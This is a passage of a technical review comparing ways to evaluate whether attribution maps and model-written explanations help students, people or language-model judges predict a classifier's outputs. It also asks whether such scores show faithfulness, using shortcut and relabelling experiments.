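| | 4,500 | 84.0 | 84.8 (attention, all layers) | 85.4 |
| | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 (attention, all layers) | 86.0 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 (attention, all layers) | 0.816 |
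| | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 (gradient norm) | 0.863 |
| | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 (gradient norm) | 0.856 |

On film reviews, students trained on 500 examples with SMaT's maps did as well as students trained on 2,000 with the best fixed maps. SMaT's lead was much smaller on images and was gone by 9,000 examples. In translation, the middle half of SMaT's scores overlapped with the middle half of the best fixed maps' scores at every training set size. Gradient norm beat SMaT at 8,400 examples, which Fernandes and colleagues attribute to chance in how they sampled the training sets.

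SMaT also had more data, because the explainer learns from the teacher's outputs on the second set of inputs, which students with fixed maps never use. The paper's formulas use the same symbol for this set and the test set used for scoring. If the two sets were the same, the comparison would favour SMaT, although 48 coefficients can carry over only a little information.

### Agreement with people

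Fernandes and colleagues also compared the maps with words that human annotators had marked in film reviews and in translations that contained errors. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5.

| Maps | Film reviews | Translation, source words | Translation, translated words |
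|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| SMaT | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Best single head, chosen using the human marks | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On film reviews, SMaT came close to the best single head without using any human marks. Fernandes and colleagues take this as evidence that the student's score is a good proxy for how human-like an explanation is, but how closely the two agree depends on the size of the training set. Ranking the first six rows by film-review AUC and by student accuracy gives a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with 1,000 training reviews, the size at which the researchers selected the SMaT explainer for this comparison. With the same AUCs, tau is 0.73 for 2,000 reviews and 0.20 for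 500. At 500 reviews, gradient × input had the best fixed maps for teaching but the lowest AUC.

For images, the researchers showed three volunteers four unlabeled maps in random order and asked which "aligns the most with how you would explain a similar decision". The volunteers were graduates or graduate students the researchers knew. TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games, turned their rankings into ratings of 4.3 for SMaT, 0.7 for attention from all layers, −2.1 for integrated gradients and −2.7 for gradient × input. The margins of error were about 0.7, so SMaT's lead is clear.

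Both comparisons measure plausibility. The volunteers did not have to predict what the teacher would do, so the study doesn't show whether SMaT's maps would help a person do that.

### Heads that teach but do not matter

SMaT's explainer can select a head that has no effect on the teacher's output, because its maps depend on the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, but not on how the teacher uses the result. Suppose one head always attends to the words of praise and blame in a review, but the teacher multiplies that head's contribution by zero. The head's map could still direct a student to useful words, and SMaT would then give the head a large coefficient.

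Researchers could test whether this happens by removing the selected heads from the teacher and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of rejected heads. Fernandes and colleagues did not report this or any other test of faithfulness. They argue that diagnostic tests miss the main goal of an explanation, which is to communicate something to a practitioner. But they urge caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone, particularly if the judgement might affect society.

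It would be useful to compare SMaT with AT2, which weights attention heads to predict the effects of deletions. If both methods gave large coefficients to the same heads of the same teacher, the heads most useful for training the student would also be informative about what the teacher's output depends on. Large coefficients on different heads would mean that optimizing for the student's score had made the explanations less faithful, at least as measured by deletions.

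The students may also have learned more from SMaT's maps about film reviews than about the teacher. With 2,000 reviews, SMaT raised agreement with the teacher from 84.8% to 92.8%. A student that always predicted the true label would agree with the teacher about 91% of the time, so most of the gain could have come from students getting better at the task. The students' accuracy on the true labels would help to settle this, but the paper reports only their agreement with the teacher.

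Maps that encode the label are unlikely, however, because SMaT withholds the maps at test time and its explainer can adjust only one coefficient per attention head. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the explainers of Treviso and Martins sometimes leaked the label by selecting only punctuation or stopwords.

### Gains for the student that shaped the maps

Fernandes and colleagues scored SMaT with students trained alongside the explainer. The explainer's coefficients could therefore adapt to a particular student's starting weights, architecture and order of training examples. Fernandes and colleagues do not report training new students with the finished maps.

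That experiment would take little compute. The researchers could freeze the coefficients and train new students on the resulting maps, starting with students of the same architecture. If these did as well as the original students, the finished maps would account for the gain. If they did worse, part of the gain would have come from the way the maps changed during training, as φ did in the one-parameter example. The researchers should also use multitask learning to train a second group of students with no attention mechanism, because every student in the SMaT experiments produced its own map from attention. An advantage in this group would be much stronger evidence that the maps themselves are useful.

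### Training written explanations

In 2020, Hase and colleagues had already trained written explanations to make a model's answers easier to predict. They trained two models together. One answers questions and explains its answers, and the other tries to predict those answers from the questions and explanations. The first model's loss has three weighted terms, which cover the task, ordinary language modelling and how much its explanations help the second model. The last term includes a penalty for leaking the answer. Unlike SMaT, this method also trains the model being explained, so that model could raise the score by becoming more predictable.

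*Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses simulatability as a training objective, for language models that explain themselves. It gives the example "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. Because such a simple policy can score well on simulatability, a system that trains a model's behaviour along with its explanations needs a separate check that the behaviour is still good.

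In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026), Malladi and Srivastava train a separate model, OPeX, to explain other models in words. The two rewards are recoverability, which measures whether an explanation lets a reader recover the explained model's outputs on examples already seen, and simulatability, which measures whether it lets the reader predict outputs on new inputs.

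Suppose a model approves loans for Anna and Ben and rejects Carl. The explanation "It approves Anna and Ben but not Carl" has perfect recoverability but is useless for predicting the decision on a new applicant, Dora. "It approves people who earn over 40,000" can score well on both recoverability and simulatability. The simulatability reward therefore discourages explanations that merely repeat the outputs, which recoverability alone would reward.

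OPeX learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several explanations for the same case, scores each one and compares it with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 give advantages of about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes explanations with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

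Malladi and Srivastava report a recoverability of about 0.99 and a simulatability of about 0.85 on tasks with structured data and text. OPeX has 8 billion parameters but outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, as well as explanations written by people. In user studies, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent baselines. These studies are stronger evidence of usefulness than SMaT's image study, because people had to use the explanations to classify.

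The difference between 0.99 and 0.85 suggests that some explanations fit the seen examples better than they describe the model's general behaviour. How impressive 0.85 is depends on what a reader could score without an explanation, for example by always guessing the most common output. Even on new inputs, a language model can still use the shortcut that Poché and colleagues found and predict the outputs from its own knowledge of the task.

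Malladi and Srivastava's "behavioral faithfulness" is also weaker than faithfulness as defined earlier, because it covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose two features always occur together, such as a hospital's name and the type of scanner it uses. An explanation that names the feature the model doesn't use would still predict every output correctly as long as the two stayed together.

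### Does the reward depend on what the explanation claims?

A reward can guide an explainer only if it varies with the explanation. If the model that predicts the outputs did not use the explanation, every explanation in a GRPO group would get the same reward and the explainer would learn nothing. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for this by comparing two simulators that predict people's decisions. The simulator given both a text and an explanation was 71.0% accurate, while one trained on the texts alone reached 60.8%, so the explanations contributed about 10 points.

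Explanations can raise the score even if many of their details are wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied systems that describe a language model's internal values in words and score each description by how well a second network can reconstruct the values from it. A false claim doesn't lower the score if changing it leaves the reconstruction the same. With one published system for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, reconstruction was well above chance, but it relied on the gist of the descriptions and depended on only about 2% of their specific claims.

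The same check would work for OPeX. Experimenters could reverse one claim at a time, such as changing "over 40,000" to "under 40,000", and record how often the reader's predictions change. For attribution maps, they could move a mark from one word to another before training the student.

Training can still make a model's explanations much more informative. In a small experiment from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions that contained cues. After two rounds of training on 800 questions, a monitor's score on 800 test questions rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The experiment used a single random seed, but it is cheap to repeat, at about $6.

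*Truthful or Fabricated?* found that training language models on preferences can make their explanations less faithful, because the reward model scores an explanation without being able to check it against the language model's decision process. The paper proposes giving the reward model a causal attribution of the output, which shows what the output depended on. For SMaT, a similar remedy would measure how much the teacher's output changes when each head is removed, and penalise large coefficients on heads whose removal has no effect.

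## Do people and language-model judges agree with the trained student?

The trained student is a substitute for the people who would use the explanations. It would be a good substitute if the attribution methods that help students most also help people most, but the experiments with people have been too small to show whether they do. Language models given the explanations in their prompts can also substitute for people, but they seem to benefit from different things than a trained student does.

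### Undergraduates predicting a classifier

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used tabular data about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test covered one type of data and one of five explanation methods. Ten people took a second test, and 39 tests with 2,166 predictions remained after exclusions.

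LIME is the only one of the five methods covered so far. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, and the model's output nearly always stays the same when the rule holds. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the output. The prototype method replaces the model with one that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest example. The composite method combines the other four.

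In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

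In the forward test, the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people couldn't succeed by giving the true label. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
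| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on income (p = 0.014) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If no method had any effect, we would still expect about one of 20 comparisons to have a p-value below 0.05. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but people were also answering the same questions a second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much repetition alone helps.

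LIME's gain of 1.0 point on film reviews is the result closest to the student experiments. Its margin of error is 9.6 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Nearly all the students' gains from any method's maps fall within that range.

Individual cases show how a map can help or fail to help a reader predict the model's output. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words LIME had marked as positive. A reader could infer that the output would stay positive, and it did. In another case, the edits changed three of the five words LIME had marked, and the output flipped. But LIME had given all five words tiny weights, so its map didn't help predict the flip.

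People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. On film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy per extra rating point was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. People's preferences, such as the volunteers' rankings of SMaT's maps, therefore can't replace a prediction test.

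Some people in the forward test struggled to remember what they had learned because they could not look back at the examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a user study that alternates training and test questions to reduce this problem. It also cites an earlier study in which visual attribution maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images.

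### Crowdworkers with maps of film reviews

Pruthi and colleagues tested how well people could predict the output of the teacher from their main film-review experiment. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, which received LIME maps, attention maps or random maps. Each worker studied 40 reviews with maps and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 reviews without maps. The teacher was again wrong on half of the reviews.

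Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random maps. None of the differences was significant (p = 0.35 for random maps against LIME, 0.14 for random maps against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

If each group had ten workers and the researchers used ordinary t-tests, these p-values correspond to 95% confidence intervals, relative to random maps, of about −14 to +2 points for attention maps and −22 to +8 for LIME. The study is evidence against a large benefit from attention maps, at least after 40 reviews. It can't exclude a benefit of 1 or 2 points, and with trained students, attention maps beat random maps by only 1.1 to 3.3 points.

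An experiment would need about 400 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy, assuming each worker makes 20 independent predictions and is right about 70% of the time. It should also include a group that sees no maps. This study had no such group, so its results don't show whether maps of any kind helped or distracted the workers.

Pruthi and colleagues suggest that people have firm preconceptions about what makes a review positive and may find it hard to set them aside after seeing a few dozen outputs. They propose letting people test their guesses about the model by querying it with their own inputs.

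### Language models as readers of many examples

*ConSim* gives a language model the task that undergraduates did in the forward test. The model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, sees 20 texts with a classifier's outputs and predicts the outputs for 20 more. The classifier was wrong on half of these 40 texts. The researchers ran 24,560 variations of the experiment for about $7, less than Hase and Bansal paid one participant for half an hour.

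They compared five ways of extracting concepts from the classifier's internal vectors. The best was non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each vector only by adding parts. Two other methods did worse than no explanation. They repeated a subset of the experiments with two Gemini models and obtained almost the same ranking of the five methods and two baselines. Kendall's tau between any two of the three rankings is between 0.81 and 0.90, compared with an average of 0.52 between trained students in the film-review experiment.

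However, the three readers may agree only on which explanations best leak the category names. When GPT-4o-mini was given the real names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. They helped only when the labels were anonymous, where an explanation can score well by leaking the names. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same way.

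Poché and colleagues extended the test to attribution maps, using LIME to mark the important words in the 20 example texts. With the real category names, the maps gave Qwen-3.5-9B a small but statistically significant gain over the same examples without maps. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 also showed small gains from explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer about 85% of the time.

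Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, because the reader's own knowledge of the task is less useful there and it has more to learn from the examples. Explicitly telling the reader to reproduce a classifier's outputs, even when its own answers differed, generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues did not test attention maps, so their results can't show whether these help language models more than other explanations do, as they did for the trained students.

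### One explanation and one new question

A language model can also read a single explanation and predict how the model that gave it will answer a related question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly. If the model says they can't, its explanation was misleading.

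Hong and Roth used this design to compare attribution maps with explanations that models write themselves. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages can't answer. Both questions in each pair were about the same passage. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

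The maps came from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer. The judge received the most important sentence, word or both in the templates described earlier. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected sentence and word as a more fluent explanation. The models also wrote their own explanations, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought) or as a short justification after it.

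The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. For the last column, DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
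| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Chain-of-thought helped most with both judges. The gain from sentences fell from 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1. Given the same sentences, the two judges made the same prediction only 29% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, adding the most important word to the sentence cut the gain for Llama almost in half, even though the judge still had the whole sentence. So the judge's predictions must depend on more than the information in the explanation.

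The sentences may also have helped for a reason unrelated to how the models work. Hong and Roth define the judge's input as including the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the judge never saw the passage, a quoted sentence could have given it the answer to the second question.

One of their examples fits this reading. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the judge guessed 1890. The model's chain-of-thought for the first question included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With this explanation, the judge correctly predicted that the model would call the second question unanswerable. The explanation gave the judge information about the passage, and any competent model would probably have given the same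 answer.

The weak results for rewritten explanations also fit. One original sentence says that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The first question was about the patent, and the rewritten version leaves out the invention. It explains the first answer just as well but no longer helps with a question about 1804.

As a control, Hong and Roth gave the judge random sentences from the passage. These raised its score for Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentences MExGen ranked highest, so the choice of sentence matters. But a sentence that answers one question is probably more likely than a random one to be relevant to another, so the control doesn't rule out this kind of help. Giving the judge the whole passage in both rounds would be a simple test.

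### Reasoning from a different model

Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain-of-thought and asked it to predict another model's answer. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

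The part of the gain specific to a model's own reasoning is smaller than these two figures suggest, because the gain also depends on which model the judge has to predict. For example, Mistral's own reasoning raised the score for Mistral by only 18.4 points. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted model fixed and changes the source of the reasoning.

| Model predicted | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
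|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

The judge predicts a model best when given that model's own reasoning, but only by about 2 points on average. Around nine-tenths of the gain remains when the reasoning comes from another model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which uses the same kind of test, also reports that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Such a gain needs to be compared with the gain from other models' explanations before it can count as information about a particular model.

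### The same explanations with a trained student

Hong and Roth's student learned from these same explanations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through the data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At test time, the student received the passage and the second question. These are its gains in exact matches for two of the teachers.

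| Explanation | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Most important sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Most important sentence and word | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Justification after the answer | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.8 | 0.0 |

For Llama, the judge and the student both did best with chain-of-thought. But the most important sentence ranked second of the six explanations for the judge and last, by a small margin, for the student. The two rankings put eight pairs in the same order and seven in the opposite order, so tau is 0.07. The student's last five scores are so close that their order means little, but the 17-point gain from sentences has clearly disappeared. One likely reason is that the student reads the passage itself, so a quoted sentence adds no information except that the teacher relied on that part. For Mistral,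 the student learned slightly more from justifications than from chain-of-thought.

Hong and Roth compared the judge with the student by calculating a Spearman correlation for each type of explanation. They report the strongest positive correlation for chain-of-thought and weaker or negative ones for the templates. The printed gains give correlations of −0.31 for sentences, −0.12 for sentences with a word and 0.64 for words alone.

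Each correlation uses six data points, an exact match score and an F1 score for each of three teachers. A teacher's two scores are closely related, so the six points give less information than six independent points would. Even with six independent points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

These correlations measure whether a given type of explanation helps the judge and the student more with the same teachers. They don't measure whether the same types of explanation help both of them most. The correlation for chain-of-thought could be high even if the student learned more from every other type.

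### Learning from many maps and reading one explanation

The readers in these experiments had very different amounts of material.

| Reader | Explained examples | Can it look at them while predicting? |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, forward test | 16 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 40 | Not reported |
| Language model reading example texts | 20 | Yes |
| Language model reading one explanation | 1 | Yes |
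| Trained student, film reviews | 1,000 to 8,000 | No |

A trained student learns from maps only through changes to its weights, so it benefits mainly from patterns that recur across many maps. Suppose a sentiment model ignores the word "hardly", which appears in 2% of reviews. A set of 2,000 training maps would include about 40 in which the word appears unmarked. A reader with 20 maps has only a 33% chance of seeing even one, and would have little reason to notice it.

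A language model that reads an explanation in its prompt can instead use details that apply only to that case. For example, the fact that a passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine is very useful for answering a second question about that passage. The student can't use this fact on other passages, and it doesn't need the fact if it can read the original passage itself.

Another difference is that people and large language models can already judge whether a film review is positive, whereas the film-review students had to learn this from the teacher's outputs, and a map could help them learn it.

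A test with one explanation and one changed input more closely matches the situation of someone who wants to know how a model will treat a slightly different loan application. The trained student is the obvious test for choosing maps to train another model. Neither test closely resembles the situation of a person who studies a few dozen maps to learn how a model behaves in general. The two studies that tested people in that situation had 39 tests and 30 workers.

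## Does a high score show that a map is faithful to the teacher?

When an attribution method's maps raise a student's score, we can conclude that they show what the teacher's outputs depend on only if three things are true. First, the student must have learned something from the maps, rather than benefiting only because they regularised its training. Second, what it learned must be about the teacher and not only about the task. Third, it must concern the words the teacher relied on, not other words that usually accompany them.

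Random maps test the first requirement. The other two are harder to test because a student can predict a teacher well while relying on completely different words. Jacovi and Goldberg trace existing tests of faithfulness to three assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can easily fail on a limited set of test inputs.

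### A teacher that reads only the studio's name

Suppose a teacher classifies film reviews by the studio's name alone. Some studios make better films than others, so the teacher's outputs match the sentiment of the review in 95% of cases.

One attribution method marks sentiment words such as "superb" and "dull", which the teacher ignores. A student that learns to recognise sentiment perfectly from these unfaithful maps will still agree with the teacher on 95% of new reviews. Another method correctly marks the studio's name. Its student has learned how the teacher treats 80% of the names in the test reviews and guesses the rest, so it agrees with the teacher on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of them, 5 points less than the student trained on the unfaithful maps.

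The result reverses on reviews where the name and the sentiment conflict. The table gives each student's agreement with the teacher in percent, assuming the second student knows 80% of the names in every group.

| Test reviews | Student that learned sentiment | Student that learned names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix, 5% conflicts | 95 | 90 |
| Name and sentiment match | 100 | 90 |
| Name and sentiment conflict | 0 | 90 |
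| Half conflicts | 50 | 90 |

The faithful maps score higher once conflicts make up more than 10% of the test set. Experimenters should therefore include many conflicts and report the agreement on them separately.

Real classifiers can behave like this teacher. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites research on BERT models trained on IMDb reviews, which largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Ratings seldom contradict the review around them, so a student that had learned only sentiment would nearly always agree with such a model. Changing only the rating, from "3 out of 10" to "8 out of 10", would expose the difference.

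### Testing on the teacher's mistakes

Experimenters rarely know which shortcut a teacher uses, so they can't always construct conflicts directly. But the teacher gets every conflict in the studio example wrong, and experimenters can find a teacher's mistakes without knowing the cause. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues tested crowdworkers on a set of reviews, half of which the teacher had got wrong. They did not do the same for the trained students, and the teacher was wrong on only about 6.5% of its test reviews.

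The BiLSTM students agreed with the teacher on at most 89.8% of reviews. A student that always predicted the true label would agree on 93.5%, so all of the students' gains could have come from learning to recognise sentiment. Pruthi and colleagues noticed in a few maps that attention and integrated gradients marked passages that convey the sentiment. A faithful map would mark those passages if the teacher relied on them, but any map that marks them is well suited to helping a student learn the task.

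The BERT-base student trained on 2,000 reviews with attention maps reached 95.2%. At most 93.5 points of that can come from reviews the teacher classified correctly. The remaining 1.7 points must come from its mistakes, so the student reproduced at least 26% of them. The true figure could be much higher, and calculating it would take only one more number, the student's accuracy on the true labels. With two categories,

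share of reviews that both get wrong = (1 + A − t − s)/2

where A is the agreement between student and teacher, t is the teacher's accuracy and s is the student's. If this student's accuracy were 94%, it would share 59% of the teacher's mistakes. If it were 97%, it would share 36%. The paper gives only the agreement, so it doesn't show whether the maps helped the student predict the mistakes.

Shared mistakes still need a control because many models misclassify the same sarcastic or ambiguous reviews. The student should reproduce more of the teacher's mistakes than an independent model of equal accuracy does. The test set also has to be large. Among 1,000 ordinary reviews, this teacher would make about 65 mistakes, so the share that a student reproduces would have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points.

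Conflict cases are easier to construct when the shortcut is known. In the Waterbirds experiment of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, every test image showed a bird on the wrong background. This experiment reverses the studio example, because the teacher used the bird while the student could rely on the background as a shortcut.

### When a faithful map does not help

A low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. If the reviews in the studio example covered only ten studios, 2,000 training reviews would include about 200 for each. A student could learn from the outputs alone how the teacher treats every studio, so faithful maps would produce no gain. If nearly every review named a different studio, the maps could direct the student to the name, but they couldn't show how the teacher treats names absent from the training reviews. Faithful maps would help most when the number of studios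 is between these extremes.

A correct map can also omit what the student needs. One of the rules that Bastings and colleagues taught their models depends on the order of two special words. The category is 0 if the words appear in one order and 1 if they appear in the other. A map that marks both words correctly shows what mattered, but it looks the same for either order, so the student has to discover from the outputs that the order matters.

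*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that, for methods that are complete and linear, two models can share a map and still respond in arbitrarily different ways when the input changes. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output, and linear if its map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties.

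For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x − x² both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 for both. If x then increases to 2, f rises to 2 but g falls to 0. The maps are correct by the method's own definition, but a student can't tell from them whether the output will rise or fall.

### Shortcuts with a known answer

Several earlier tests avoid using a student by building a teacher whose shortcut the experimenters know. Bastings and colleagues invented words that appeared in none of the original texts. They inserted these words at random positions in copies of some of the texts and assigned each copy's category using a rule about the words. Adding the copies made the dataset 20% larger.

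To check that BERT had learned the rule, the experimenters tested it on texts that all contained the special words. BERT scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%. Since nothing else in the test texts revealed the category, BERT must have used the special words. They then measured precision, the share of a map's highest-scoring words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut.

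The next table compares their precision for BERT on IMDb reviews with the student results of Pruthi and colleagues, who also explained a BERT model trained on IMDb. For LIME and integrated gradients, it uses the versions that generally did best in the shortcut test.

| Method | One word | Two words, any order | Two words, order matters | Student's average gain over random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
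| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

Gradient norm is the best of these methods at finding shortcuts, but its maps helped students barely more than random maps did. Integrated gradients helped students most and came third at finding two-word shortcuts. The task-knowledge problem would produce this pattern if integrated gradients marked more sentiment words on ordinary reviews, but other explanations are possible.

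One reason the results may differ is that the tests reward different parts of a map. If a method ranks the special word third, its precision for a one-word shortcut is zero, but a student given the top 10% of a 200-word review would still receive that word among the top 20. The papers may also have used different versions of integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient × input, but in the student experiment the top words of the two methods overlapped by only 0.16.

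The ranking also depends on the teacher. For an LSTM, gradient norm had a precision of only about 0.5 on six of nine datasets, while gradient × input found every one-word shortcut. All the results come from a single training run per model.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticise some earlier tests of this kind because the model could succeed without the planted feature. In one test, the background of each photo perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird, and the correct map was supposed to mark only the background. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same photos, it could classify them from either the background or the animal alone.

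To solve this, they first break the link between the original inputs and the labels. In the binary case, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. From the original inputs alone, no model can then expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% when r = 0.5. They then add a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on all the positive images. A model that scores 95% must be using the watermark.

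For text, they assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with attention classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs). The result doesn't carry over directly to the attention maps that did best with students, because those came from BERT. A BiLSTM also mixes each word's vector with its neighbours before applying attention, so the model can pick up an article by attending to the word next to it.

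The image results were better, but still far from perfect. SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed on average 69% of its total score inside a planted region that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there, and a correct map close to 100%. Maps often marked a watermark more reliably when it was present than when its absence decided the output.

### The student test with a known shortcut

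Random relabelling would remove the task-knowledge problem from the student test too. Experimenters could assign random labels to film reviews, add a studio name that depends on the label, and train a teacher on these reviews. Sentiment would then predict the teacher's output only half the time, so a map that helped a student learn sentiment would give it no advantage. The test would need hundreds of studio names, because a student could learn a one-word rule from the teacher's outputs without any maps.

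Such an experiment could help explain the contradictory rankings. If gradient norm's maps helped students most when sentiment was useless, the task would probably explain their poor results on ordinary reviews. If the maps highlighted the names but still didn't help, the problem would be how students learn from maps.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a version with people as students. Their classifier was meant to tell huskies from wolves but used the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied images with the classifier's outputs and maps, then predicted its outputs for new images shown without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, so unlike in Hase and Bansal's study, nobody answered the same questions twice.

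One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of each image's visually striking regions, which contain no information about the classifier. The researchers repeated the experiment with a leaf classifier, whose strategy was unfamiliar to most people, and with ImageNet photos, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Each condition had about 30 participants. The table gives their average accuracy over three sessions, in percent.

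| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Visually striking regions | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the husky task, compared with no maps, GradCAM raised people's accuracy at predicting the classifier by 21 points, and the uninformative maps lowered it by 3. Knowing the animals can't explain the gain, because anyone who relied on the animal would have mispredicted the classifier whenever the background suggested the other animal. Here a high score is good evidence that the maps showed people what the classifier used.

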